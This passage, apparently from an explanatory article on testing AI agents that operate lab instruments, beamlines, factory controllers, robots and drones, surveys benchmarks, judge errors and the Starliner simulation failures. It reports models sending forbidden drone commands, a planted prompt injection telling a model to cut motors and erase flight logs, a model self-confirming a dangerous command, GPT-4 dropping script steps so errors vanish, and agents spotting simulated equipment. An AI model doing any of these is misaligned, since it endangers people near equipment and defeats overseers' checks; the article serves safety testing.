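The failures came from a small model, Qwen2.5, which sometimes put the steps of a sequence in the wrong order. When dos Reis and Dravid ran the 15 tests once on each of five models, all five, including Qwen2.5, passed every test, so a developer who stopped after that run would have missed the problem.

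### What a test of decisions needs

A language model's choices vary from run to run, so a single run is only one sample of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent completes a heating task in 24 of 30 independent runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 63 to 90 percent. Even if the true rate is 80 percent, a laboratory that runs the procedure once each working day will get through a five-day week without a failure only about a third of the time.

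The equipment in the test also has to respond to the agent. Suppose the task is to heat the block described in the first section to 60 degrees and then add a sample. An agent that adds the sample immediately will pass with a stub that always reports 60, but a simulator will show that the block was still cold.

An agent's run is harder to judge than the adapter's test, in which the adapter either refused the value 70,000 or did not. An agent can reach a goal in several good ways, and it can also reach the right final state in a bad way. The heating task ends with the block at 60 degrees and a sample in it, regardless of whether the heating or the loading came first. The judge (the rule, model, measurement or person that decides whether a run succeeded) therefore needs a record of what happened during the run.

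### Laboratory instruments rebuilt from recorded data

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combine these elements for condensed-matter physics in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*. Their software, InstrMCP, connects an agent to instruments through MCP and a notebook in which the agent writes and runs measurement code. Their benchmark, Q-DevBench, has 37 tasks that physicists contributed along with data from real experiments. Eighteen tasks concern the flow of current through materials, 17 images from scanning probes, and two calibration or the choice of a physical model.

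In one task, the agent must pass a range of currents through a superconducting sample at several temperatures. The voltage rises as a power of the current, and the agent must find the temperature at which the exponent is 3, which is the temperature where the superconducting state changes.

Most of the virtual instruments interpolate between recorded readings. If the original experimenters took readings at 10 and 20 millivolts and the agent asks for 15, the instrument returns a value between the two. The agent cannot open the data files or the marking scheme, so it has to plan and carry out a measurement.

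Cai and colleagues tested ten configurations of three commercial coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each configuration attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. A language model, GPT-5.2, reviewed the code and graded each run from 0 to 4 against the task's marking scheme. The mean grade was 1.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 2.22, followed by GPT-5.3-codex with 2.19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest with 1.52. Newer models have since replaced all three.

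Only the models at the top and bottom of the ranking differ reliably from each other. Cai and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the 37 task averages rather than the individual runs, because five attempts at one task resemble each other. Each model also ran inside its own company's agent program, so the grades reflect the model and program together.

The agents met 70 to 83 percent of the marking schemes' criteria for measurement, such as finding the instruments, setting up a sweep and collecting the data. They met only 28 to 46 percent of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right number.

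To find out why, Cai and colleagues gave nine of the configurations a clean set of measurements and asked only for the analysis. Opus 4.6 met 79 percent of the analysis criteria, up from 46, and GPT-5.3-codex met 81 percent, up from 44. They estimate that this closes about two thirds of the gap between measurement and analysis. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from doing the analysis at the end of a long session of tool calls. However, the comparison both removes the session and replaces the agent's own data with good data, so it cannot separate their effects.

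The high measurement scores may not carry over to real instruments, because the simulated ones are much easier to use. Mistakes in operating them accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the missing marks. The simulated instruments do not drift, and their readings are clean except in a few tasks with added noise. They have no hysteresis, which is the tendency of a magnet, for example, to respond differently depending on whether the field is rising or falling. They also settle instantly. On a real cryostat, an agent that changes the temperature and reads the sample a second later gets a wrong value, while on the virtual one it gets the recorded value for the new temperature. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out most decisions about how long to wait, how many readings to average and how closely to space them. It also does not reward an agent for choosing a quick measurement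 over a slow one.

In a real laboratory, InstrMCP prompts the experimenter to approve each piece of code that could change an instrument's settings. The benchmark approves everything automatically so that runs can proceed unattended. The results therefore describe the agents without that supervision and don't measure whether an experimenter would catch a bad command.

### Comparing what two scripts did to a beamline

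For some tasks, a developer can compare the agent's actions with an expert's instead of writing a marking scheme. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) does this at a beamline of the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and a beamline is one of the experimental stations around it. A language model receives a request such as "move the sample by 5.8 and align it" and writes a short Python script, so it makes its decisions in advance instead of one tool call at a time.

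They argue that ordinary ways of checking code are inadequate for beamline scripts. A unit test gives a function an input and compares the output with a known answer, which suits a function that sorts a list. But a beamline script may return nothing, since its purpose is to move motors and change the temperature of a stage. Each command also starts from wherever the last one left the equipment, and the timing matters. Comparing the script's text with an expert's is no better, because it penalizes a correct script that uses a different kind of loop but barely penalizes one that moves a motor to −10 instead of +10.

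EnvTrace runs the script in what its developers call a control-logic digital twin, which has the same named variables as the real beamline and tracks each motor's position. The comparison then has four steps.

1. The system runs the expert's reference script and logs every change to a variable, with its name, new value and time.
2. It does the same with the model's script.
3. It lines up the two logs, much as a word processor compares two versions of a document, and calculates the share of changes that match in both name and value.
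4. It compares the timing of the matching changes and, in tasks that involve heating, the two temperature curves.

For a task without heating, the score is

score = 0.8 × (share of matching changes) + 0.2 × (timing score)

In the request above, one model moved the sample correctly but then called the nonexistent function `aligned` instead of `align`. Half of the changes matched and the timing score was perfect, so the script scored 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

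The method's weakness is that its reference is only one expert's way of doing the job, so a sensible alternative can score only slightly higher than a real error. One request was for a grid of measurements 0.3 millimetres wide and 0.6 high. GPT-5 scored 0.65 for a zigzag scan, which visits the same points with less movement as long as the stage starts at the corner of the grid. An open model called Athene-v2 scored 0.53 after it confused "move to" with "move by", which made its steps accumulate and stretched the first column to 1.2 millimetres, twice the height requested.

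Human experts can also lose points for valid scripts that differ from the reference. On 20 complicated requests that needed loops or conditions, two beamline scientists scored 94 and 85 percent, and the best of 31 models scored 91. When a full match was required, the scientists passed only 55 and 40 percent of the requests, although they had debugged their scripts in the simulator first. One scientist might return the sample to its starting position after a scan while another leaves it where it is, and both are right. EnvTrace reduces but does not remove this problem by accepting several reference scripts for a request and scoring against the closest.

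An average can also hide a dangerous step. In one of the beamline's standard scans, a single line of code causes 94 changes. If 93 match and the last drives a motor into the detector, the script still scores about 99 percent. The twin would not reveal the collision either. Van der Vleuten and colleagues designed it to check the sequence, values and timing of commands, and it does not produce detector images or model heating. For equipment that can break, a judge needs a separate list of things that must never happen.

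### Factory controllers: reading the code, running it, running the plant

Research on factory controllers allows a direct comparison of weaker and stronger evidence. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Several groups now use language models to write PLC programs.

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four systems on 65 tasks, each of which required adding a section of control code to an existing plant project. Their own system, also called SemaPLC, makes the model compile, run and repair its code until the checks pass. The three earlier systems, LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, use different combinations of compiler feedback, retrieved examples and formal proof. Every system ran with the same seven language models.

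The static test searches the program's text for required features, such as a particular constant or a call to a particular function. The dynamic test runs the program in a controller runtime, forces its inputs to chosen values, and compares its outputs over time with those of a correct program.

| System | Programs that compile (%) | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7 | 75.7 | 22.4 |
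| Agents4PLC | 71.2 | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5 | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4 | 81.6 | 52.2 |

All four systems score within 10 points of one another on the static test, but on the dynamic test SemaPLC is 21 points ahead of the next best, and LLM4PLC drops from second place to last.

Code that does not compile scores zero, which explains part of the gap in dynamic scores. Dividing each dynamic score by the share of programs that compiled gives a rough score per compiled program: 38 for LLM4PLC, 43 for Agents4PLC, 39 for AutoPLC and 58 for SemaPLC. SemaPLC's lead shrinks but remains substantial. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary from run to run, so the small differences among the other three may be due to chance.

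Running the code can reveal errors that compiling it misses. One refinery task called for a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. A draft from SemaPLC compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. When the system forced the low-flow signal on, the setpoint was 2,500 instead of 500, and the model corrected the code.

A higher error count in these tests does not necessarily mean the code is worse. When Tu and colleagues added SemaPLC's checks one at a time, the share of outputs with a wrong value rose from 2 to 24 percent, while the share of correct outputs rose from 23 to 54 percent. Wrong values became more common because far more programs ran and produced outputs, which let the test observe mistakes it had previously missed.

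In the dynamic test, the tester still sets the inputs, and the program's outputs don't drive any equipment, real or simulated. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects each program to simulated grippers, lifts and conveyors, whose sensors feed back into the next cycle. A program might tell a gripper to close, wait for a fixed time and then raise a lift. Its outputs are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, even within its specification, the lift goes up without the part.

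PLCWorld has 100 tasks. The program for each task runs under several conditions, such as slower devices or different starting positions, for a total of 473 cases. The easy tasks involve one basic function, the medium ones combine functions within one job, and the hard ones involve separate jobs that share equipment. GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback. Its programs succeeded in 84.0 percent of easy cases and 84.1 percent of medium ones, but only 24.5 percent of hard ones.

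Kim and colleagues count safety violations separately from task success, so a case can succeed even if, for example, the program moves a device without the required interlock. In the hard tasks on moving materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 4 percent, but both broke a safety rule in more than half of the cases that ran. A combined score could have hidden how often Gemini broke safety rules, because its success rate was higher.

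PLCWorld also casts doubt on the benefit of self-checking. Kim and colleagues adapted SemaPLC and the three other systems to their tasks, using GPT-5.5 in all of them, but none consistently improved the results. In hard cases of moving materials, the adapted SemaPLC succeeded 10 percent of the time, against 29 percent for GPT-5.5 alone. The adaptations and their limited budgets may explain some of this, so it does not refute the gains that Tu and colleagues measured, but it suggests that feedback from a running controller is of limited help when the difficulty lies in the plant.

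A program from Agents4PLC shows how self-checking can fail. The task was to hand a part to a receiver. The model wrote a program that kept the gripper closed until the receiver confirmed that it had the part. The model also wrote the properties for checking the program, and these required the same order. The program passed the check, but in the simulated plant the receiver could not confirm a part that the gripper was still holding, so both waited forever. Independent evidence has to come from something that does not share the model's misunderstanding. In PLCWorld, the plant model provides that evidence, but Kim and colleagues have not compared it with measurements from real equipment.

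### When the judge is wrong

Wrongly judging whether an attempt succeeded can distort a test as badly as an inaccurate simulation. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of three benchmarks for robot arms, found 40 faults that let a failed attempt count as a success. In RoboTwin 2.0, the main cause was that the rules checked the gripper's commanded position instead of the actual position of its fingers. This is like reading the heater's target temperature and concluding that the block is hot.

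Errors also occur in the other direction. According to the audit, success rates are too high in RoboCasa365, partly too high in RoboTwin, and too low in RoboDojo. No single correction would work for all three.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, studied ways to speed up the neural networks that control robots. The faster versions only approximate the original's calculations, yet they sometimes scored higher. This made the researchers suspicious, so they audited seven simulation benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design weaknesses. The benchmarks tested robot controllers, not agents that call tools, but an agent's developer could make any of the same mistakes.

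In one task, the instruction was to place a shoe on a mat, but the success rule also required the toe to point in a particular direction. When Chen and colleagues removed that requirement, the original controller's success rate rose from 65 to 74 percent and a faster version's from 68 to 69, which put the original ahead. In another task, a robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. When a faster version knocked the bottle off the table and it rolled into the target area, the rule counted a success. Once the rule also checked that the gripper had been above the bin just before the bottle fell, that version's score dropped from 28 to 22 percent, while the original's stayed at 24.

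Some bugs were in the test set-up. One program told the robot to turn on a stove and then checked that the stove was off. In another benchmark, the starting point and the destination could be the same kitchen counter, so the robot could pass without moving. In a third case, two runs with the same random seed, the number that should make them identical, could receive different instructions, so a developer repeating a test could not tell whether the agent or the test had changed.

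Mismatches between instructions and rules affect language-model agents too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed runs by OpenRUA, which uses a coding agent to program robots. In about a quarter of the failures, the success rule either contradicted the instruction or included a condition that the instruction left out. Tu and colleagues had similar trouble with 117 controller tasks they took from earlier work. Engineers found faults in the answer checks for 43 of the tasks. Even after the repairs, the formal verifier could not reach a verdict on any of the 174 properties it examined in programs with timers, and a missing verdict is scored as a failure.

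When no simple rule can grade a run, developers increasingly ask a language model to judge it. Cai and colleagues tested their judge by having a second model, GPT-5.4, regrade 207 runs. It gave the same grade in 79 percent of cases and was slightly more generous on average. But both models worked from the same automatic review of the agent's code, so a mistake in that review would have affected both grades. The two models also come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a physicist.

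Judging success from pictures is harder still. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects, mostly from real robots, and tested whether 13 systems based on vision-language models could tell if each attempt had succeeded. The systems were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a judge recognizes. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.77. The judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts are properly in contact.

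A judge like that shrinks the differences between agents. Suppose it gets 77 percent of successes right and 77 percent of failures right. If an agent's true success rate is s, the measured rate will be

0.77 × s + 0.23 × (1 − s) = 0.23 + 0.54 × s

Two agents with true rates of 60 and 80 percent will appear to have rates of 55 and 66 percent. If the judge is right 60 percent of the time, they will appear to have rates of 52 and 56 percent. More runs make the measured rates more precise but do not bring them closer to the true ones.

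Developers can address this by testing the judge before using it. To see whether PLCWorld's judge missed failures, Kim and colleagues wrote 542 programs that were wrong in known ways and confirmed that each one triggered the rule meant to catch it. They also checked whether the judge rejected good work by running 72 correct programs that solved tasks differently from the reference solutions, and it accepted them all. For the heating task, a developer could write one script that adds the sample too early and another that heats the block in two stages, then check that the judge fails only the first.

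### Separate scores for the model and its guard

Most systems that let an agent control equipment have a release gate, a check outside the model that a command must pass before it reaches the device. The microscope server's gate blocks any command to tilt the stage beyond 80 degrees. When dos Reis and Dravid told an agent to tilt it to 95 degrees, the agent sent the command, the server rejected it, and the simulated stage did not move. The gate passed that test, but the model had sent an unsafe command.

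With enough trials, a developer can measure separately how often the model declines an unsafe order and how often the software blocks the resulting command. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes DroneServer, software through which language models fly drones. In 110 simulated trials, an operator ordered the drone to cross a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. The drone stayed inside every time. The model declined the order in 48 trials and sent the command in the other 62, but the server rejected it each time.

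The combined result, 110 out of 110, would have been the same if the models had obeyed every order and the server had blocked them all, or if the models had declined every order and the server had no working geofence. The separate figures are more informative. The models sent the forbidden command in 56 percent of trials, so the drone would have little protection if someone entered the geofence boundary wrongly at a real site. The server blocked all 62 forbidden commands, but it was tested only when a model sent one. A script that sends commands straight to the server would test it more thoroughly, with targets just inside the boundary, just outside it and far beyond. The models' 48 refusals are harder to rely on, since a model might act differently if the order were worded differently or if it recognized that the drone was simulated.

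A second set of trials showed that a model can get past a confirmation step by returning the code the server sends it. The developers planted text instructing the model to cut the drone's motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server refused the climb because it exceeded the altitude limit, and it rejected every made-up confirmation code, whether the code came from a model or the planted text. But the server also sent the model a genuine code for confirming dangerous commands. Grok 4.20 sent that code back and cut the motors in all ten trials with reasoning switched off, but refused every time with reasoning switched on. A confirmation step adds little protection if the model sending a command can also confirm it, so the code for a command that could bring down a drone should go to a person.

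In another trial, GPT-5.2 sent an emergency-stop command, which cuts the motors and did not yet require a code, and then refused the rest of the planted instructions. The drone was on the ground with its motors disarmed, so nothing moved. The developers first scored the trial as a pass because the missing check was their mistake. They later changed the score to a failure and added the check.

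## Why a pass against a stand-in may not hold on the real machine

Suppose an agent and its adapter pass every test against a simulated heater. A developer who concludes that they will also work safely on the real one is making five assumptions.

1. Interface: the real heater accepts the same commands as the stand-in and gives the same replies.
2. State and timing: its temperature changes in the same way and at the same speed.
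3. Coverage: the tests include the situations that the real heater will meet.
4. Judge: whatever decided that the runs succeeded was right.
5. Behaviour: the agent acts the same way when the equipment is real.

If one of these five premises is false, the system may still work, but the tests no longer give a good reason to expect it. Even if a developer is 95 percent sure of each premise, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent, because the five 5 percent doubts could add up to 25 percent.

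A test on the real heater also depends on coverage and on the judge. It may take place on a calm day, without the draught that slows the heating, and its judge can misread the result as easily as in a simulation. Judges made mistakes in several of the benchmarks in the previous section, and the next section examines whether agents behave differently when the equipment is simulated. The rest of this section covers the interface, state and timing, and coverage.

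### Mistakes that the adapter and the mock share

A mock reflects its author's understanding of the device, which usually comes from the manual. Suppose a heater's manual numbers registers from 1, as many do, and lists the target temperature as register 40. Modbus messages number registers from 0, so the adapter should send 39. A developer who doesn't know this writes an adapter that sends 40 and a mock that stores the target at 40. Because the two agree, every test passes. On the real heater, the same message reaches the next register, which might hold a read-only measurement or an alarm limit.

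Tests against a mock catch more mistakes when someone other than the adapter's author writes the mock. Suppose a register map contains 100 facts and developers misread 2 percent of them. The adapter will contain two mistakes on average. If its author also writes the mock from the same understanding, the tests will find neither. If a second developer reads the manual independently, the chance that both misread a given fact is 0.02 × 0.02, so on average only 0.04 mistakes will stay hidden because both developers misread the same fact. The real gain is smaller, because ambiguous sentences tend to mislead both readers.

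That independence is easy to lose when one coding agent writes the adapter, the mock and the tests in a single session, as it can. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved code changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 software projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. In Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices, 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added mocks.

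The difference is less striking within individual projects. In those with at least 50 agent commits, the typical shares were 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other contributors, which Hora and Robbes class as a small effect. In projects with fewer agent commits, the effect was negligible. Hora and Robbes also counted every kind of test double as a mock and did not check whether the mocks matched the components they replaced. So the figures show that agents use mocks often, but they don't measure how many of those mocks are wrong, which matters because a wrong mock can make a faulty program pass.

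Two independent authors can still make the same mistake if they both work from an incomplete document. The interface documents for Starliner, a crew capsule that Boeing built for NASA, were incomplete when it first flew to orbit, without a crew, in December 2019. Behind the capsule's cabin is a service module, which separates before re-entry and fires its thrusters to move clear. The service module's propulsion controller uses a "jet map" to identify the thrusters and valves, and it needs one map while the two modules are attached and another after they separate. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, told reporters, including SpaceNews, that Boeing had taken the controller from an older design and that the documents defining its interface included only the map for the attached modules.

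When Boeing tested this part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster test firings, so Boeing used an emulator, a program that imitates the controller. The emulator did not have the correct map either, so the test did not reveal the error. A separate clock error early in the flight led NASA and Boeing to review the software for the later phases. The controller was back in the laboratory by then, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. Engineers re-ran the separation sequence with it, found the wrong map, and sent the spacecraft a correction about three hours before landing. A member of NASA's safety panel said in remarks published by The Space Review that without the correction, the thrusters would have fired wrongly, which could have caused a catastrophic failure.

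This is close to a controlled comparison. The same sequence, run with the real controller instead of the emulator, exposed a fault that the earlier test had missed, although by then the engineers were also looking for problems. The joint NASA and Boeing review team called for more realistic software tests, with emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues".

The best defence of mocks is that most interface mistakes show up as soon as the real device replies. If a heater rejects the first write, the developer knows something is wrong with the address, and testing against the mock has already removed most of the other bugs that could confuse the search. A contract test can find such mistakes systematically. This defence works for everyday commands but is weaker for rare ones, such as an emergency shutdown. Starliner, for example, needed its second jet map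 only once, near the end of the flight. Developers should therefore send rare commands to a real controller early, preferably with no moving parts attached.

A stand-in's interface can also offer functions that the real machine lacks. Many simulators can return to a saved state or report the exact position of every object, which a real workbench cannot do. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, Embodied First Exam, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra programs simulated robots. With only the robot's sensors and no resets, the model succeeded in 28 percent of the tests. Unlimited resets and saved states raised that to 53 percent, exact information about objects raised it to 45 percent, and both together raised it to 68 percent. A developer who leaves these functions switched on could therefore more than double the agent's apparent success rate. Developers can avoid this by removing every tool that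 the real device will not have.

### Equipment that responds to commands

Even with a correct interface, a controller can fail because its own actions lead it into states that its test data never contained. For example, in *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to develop controllers for a motorized endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The controllers had to pass the tip through a 10-millimetre hole in a piece of silicone. Each attempt started 5 centimetres away, with the hole visible but off-centre.

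The agent had no recordings of this task, but it had 100 of one endoscope steering towards a target in a pig's stomach and 100 of another moving through a model of a colon. The researchers suggested combining the two skills by lining up with the hole and then advancing. In the agent's first design, a neural network trained on the stomach recordings controlled the steering. If the network called for only slight bending four times in a row, the controller treated the tip as aligned and commanded a forward movement of 16.7 motor units.

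The agent checked this design by replaying recorded images to the controller and looking at the commands it produced. As intended, the controller advanced more often when the target was close to the centre than when it was far from it.

On the physical endoscope, the controller failed in all 16 attempts, and the operator had to make an emergency stop every time. In half of them, the tip lunged forward within about 0.15 seconds. The endoscope's software sends commands 20 times a second, so if the controller made one prediction per cycle, the fourth came 0.15 seconds after the first. The controller therefore seems to have advanced at almost its first opportunity, before it could have steered much. It also had no way to stop when it touched something.

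Replay cannot show how steering errors accumulate. Suppose a controller steers half a degree too far to the left in every cycle. In replay, its error is half a degree each time, because the next image shows where the original operator steered. On a real device running 20 cycles a second, the tip will be 10 degrees off course after one second unless the controller corrects itself.

Ng and colleagues also found that a low error in replay can be almost meaningless. They tried a rule that ignored the image and repeated the previous recorded action. It matched the recordings better than their trained controllers did, because endoscope movements are smooth and each action resembles the one before. On a real endoscope, with no recorded actions to copy, the rule would be useless.

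Replay is one of the weakest ways to test a controller that acts on what it sees, so it would be unfair to blame simulation in general for this failure. A simulator that shifted the camera's view after each command would probably have exposed the lunge, even with crude physics. Part of the problem was visible in the program itself, which contained the sudden jump to 16.7 units. A limit on how much the forward command can increase in one cycle would have blocked that jump, and the next design included one.

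Physical trials then supplied information that the recordings lacked. The next design succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts, and its third revision in 17. For the last two revisions, the agent used failed attempts as training data, treating the moments just before a failure as examples of when to stop advancing. A comparison controller that learned only from its own successes never succeeded in more than 3 of 21 attempts. Ng and colleagues caution that the two lines of development also differed in their instructions and settings, so training on failures may not explain the whole difference. A simulator could have supplied similar examples, but only if it modelled contact with the silicone well enough.

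Even a simulator that responds to commands leaves out anything its developers did not think to model, such as the foaming of protein samples at Genentech. Only physical changes could reduce the errors the foaming caused, and Anthropic attributes Claude's difficulty in recognizing this to the fact that it learns about the physical world through text and images.

A mock that tracks only volumes does not simulate foam, so every error in it comes from the software or the order of the steps. An agent that responds to an error by looking for a bug will do well on this mock. In a laboratory, where foam can also cause errors, the same agent might rewrite working code, or repeat a mixing step and produce more foam.

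Once someone has seen foam cause an error, developers can make the mock return the same error, without modeling the physics of bubbles, and test whether the agent stops and asks a person to look at the sample. But they can only write this test after the problem has been seen, and it doesn't prepare the agent for the next unexpected problem.

### Steps and situations that the tests leave out

A test gives evidence only about the commands it runs. In early 2023, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write scripts for the OT-2, a liquid-handling robot made by Opentrons (*LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, 2023). They ran each script in the company's simulator. If a script failed, they gave GPT-4 the error message to revise it, with a limit of five attempts. They counted any script that ran without errors as a success.

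The first task was to replace the liquid in which cells were growing. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 succeeded on the first attempt in 13 of 22 sessions and within five attempts in 21 of them. The researchers then gave it a longer published procedure, which tests whether cells are alive and whether a substance is toxic to them. The resulting script also ran without errors, but they found on reading it that it avoided the errors without carrying out the operations in the instructions.

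The simulator correctly checked the commands in the script, but it never received commands for the missing operations. Repeated correction may encourage such omissions, because deleting a difficult step also removes its error message. GPT-4 is long out of date, but any model that revises a script until the errors stop could omit steps in the same way.

A developer can catch a script that does nothing by checking what the script accomplished. If the instructions are to remove 2 millilitres of old liquid from each of six wells and add 2 millilitres of new liquid, the test can add up the simulated transfers and fail the script if the totals don't match.

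Tests can also miss a fault that begins in one phase of a task and causes trouble in another, as Starliner's clock error did. After the capsule separated from its Atlas V rocket, it should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit, but its clock was 11 hours wrong. The joint review found that the capsule had copied the time from the rocket before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. The capsule's software therefore treated the firing as long past and skipped it. Ground controllers eventually commanded the firing, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the International Space Station.

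Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which operates the rocket, had run joint simulations of the launch, but these ended when the capsule separated, before the engine firing due about half an hour after liftoff. Mulholland said running the test for a few more minutes would have revealed the error. Boeing had split the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Spaceflight Now quotes him as denying that the team had tried to take shortcuts.

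When testers run a system in segments, they usually have to supply the starting state for each one. That state is a stand-in for all the earlier phases, so the test can miss faults that arose in them. If the testers give the spacecraft the correct time at the start of the orbital segment, its engines will fire on schedule, whatever went wrong during the launch.

The laboratory heater keeps its target of 60 degrees after a session ends. If developers reset the mock before every procedure, they won't see what happens when the next agent loads a sample that has to stay cool. Li and colleagues warn that resetting only to convenient states leaves out those in which a program most needs testing. Developers should therefore run some procedures one after another without a reset, and start others from an awkward state, such as a hot block or a half-full tank.

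Reviews of the Starliner flight led to 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation (Via Satellite, 2020). They included an end-to-end test before each flight (Universe Today). Before Starliner's second flight, teams simulated a whole mission, from 26 hours before launch through docking to landing (SciTechDaily). That flight, also uncrewed, reached the station and landed safely in May 2022 (NASA, 2022).

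Longer simulations did not establish whether Starliner's thrusters would keep working. During the first crewed flight, in 2024, the propulsion system developed problems in orbit. Engineers then fired a real thruster on the ground under conditions like those of the approach to the station. It lost performance much as the thrusters in space had, according to NASA's *Uncrewed Starliner Undocks from Station for Return to Earth*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that investigators later identified hardware failures and gaps in equipment qualification. The ground tests depended on the right conditions as well as a real thruster, since a short firing under gentler conditions might have shown nothing unusual.

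### Faults that are easier to find with a stand-in

A stand-in can provide better coverage than the real machine because testers can deliberately inject faults. Suppose the heater's sensor sticks at 45 degrees while the block is warming up. The controller, whose target is 60, keeps heating at full power. By the heater equation from the first section, the true temperature passes 60 degrees after about nine minutes and 75 after about 21, while the agent still reads 45. A simulator can show, without ruining a sample, whether the agent notices that the reading has stopped changing.

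*Avis* (2021) analysed 44 sensor-related bugs in drone software, about a third of which had serious symptoms. Of the 44, 47 percent appeared when a sensor failed with the environment and hardware at their default settings. Others appeared only in particular conditions, such as wind or humidity, or on a particular aircraft. A basic simulator with fault injection could therefore expose roughly half of these bugs, but finding the rest would depend on whether the testers had included the right conditions or aircraft.

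A good simulator can also find errors that no check of the program's text would catch. The robot manufacturer ABB supplies a simulator, RobotStudio, that runs programs on a virtual version of its controller. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, connected a language model to RobotStudio through an MCP server with 16 tools. The model wrote programs in ABB's own programming language. Before each program ran, one check tested whether its structure was complete, and another tested whether it included the tools, signals and movements the user had requested.

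In one task, a suction tool picked up boxes from a conveyor and placed them on a pallet. For boxes 100 millimetres high, the program released each box with the tool 40 millimetres above the box's top. When 200-millimetre boxes replaced them, the same release point was 60 millimetres below the top. The program was still valid and the arm could reach every position, so the structural check missed the error. The second check caught it only partly because it had no model of the suction tool's shape. In the simulator, the box did not detach from the tool, and raising the release point by 100 millimetres fixed this.

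Another task was to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. The program worked on the first attempt with the shorter boxes. With the taller ones, on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. The third attempt placed six boxes before one of the robot's wrist joints went out of range. The program had been returning the arm to a home position with that joint at about 112 degrees. The successful version first moved the joint close to zero, then let the controller determine how to bring the arm home.

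RobotStudio also reduces the risk of a shared misreading, because ABB, rather than the developer who writes the adapter, decides how its virtual controller responds. But Zhou and colleagues used a single simulated work area that people had prepared in advance, and they did not run the programs on a real robot. Their examples show how a vendor's simulator can find errors, but they don't establish how often it does or how many remain. The simulated symptom may also differ from the real one. A real tool can't sit inside a solid box, so the wrong release height would more likely crush or jam the box. This difference hardly matters if the simulation leads the developer to correct the height.

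The table lists what each kind of test can reveal. It assumes that the test triggers the fault and that the judge recognizes it.

| Fault | Mock | Simulator | Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or a missing range check in the adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a risk of damage |
| Misread manual, such as a wrong register address | Only if someone else wrote the mock and read the manual correctly | Only if its interface comes from the vendor or another independent source | Yes | Yes |
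| Requirement missing from the documents, such as Starliner's second jet map | No | Only if it runs the vendor's own control software | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| Lost connection, or a write with an unknown outcome | Yes, on demand | Only if it imitates the connection | Yes, on demand | Yes, but hard to cause at a chosen moment |
| Fault in the device's firmware | No | Only if it runs the same firmware | Yes | Yes |
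| Unreachable position or wrong release height | No | Yes, if the geometry is right | Yes, if the simulated geometry is right | Yes, with a risk of collision |
| Controller that fails once its own movements change what it sees | No | Yes, if the sensor readings respond to its commands | Yes, if the simulated readings respond to its commands | Yes |
| Wrong state carried from one phase to the next, such as Starliner's clock error | Only if it keeps that state and the test includes both phases | Only if the test includes both phases | Only if the test includes both phases | Only if the test includes both phases |
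| Sensor stuck at a believable value | The false reading, but not its physical consequences | Yes, with the consequences | Yes, with simulated consequences | Yes, but rarely safe to cause |
| Foam, wear or a thruster that loses performance | Only the symptoms, once someone has added them | Only if someone has modelled the cause | Only if someone has modelled the cause | Yes, under the right conditions |

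## Whether agents behave the same when the equipment is simulated

A language model can distinguish a mock from a real heater because it processes every reply in full and has learned roughly how laboratory equipment behaves. An ordinary control program can do so only if someone has written code to check. A real sensor's readings vary slightly, while a simple mock may report exactly 60.0 every time. A tool name like `mock_heater` or a serial number like TEST-001 is a more obvious clue. The `meta` field in IndustriConnect's replies could also show an agent an address on the developer's own computer and a response time of about a millisecond.

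A pause in simulated time can also be a clue that the equipment isn't real. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a benchmark, ReactHuman, that pauses its simulation while the model works out a response to a hazard. In a real room, the scene would keep changing during that time.

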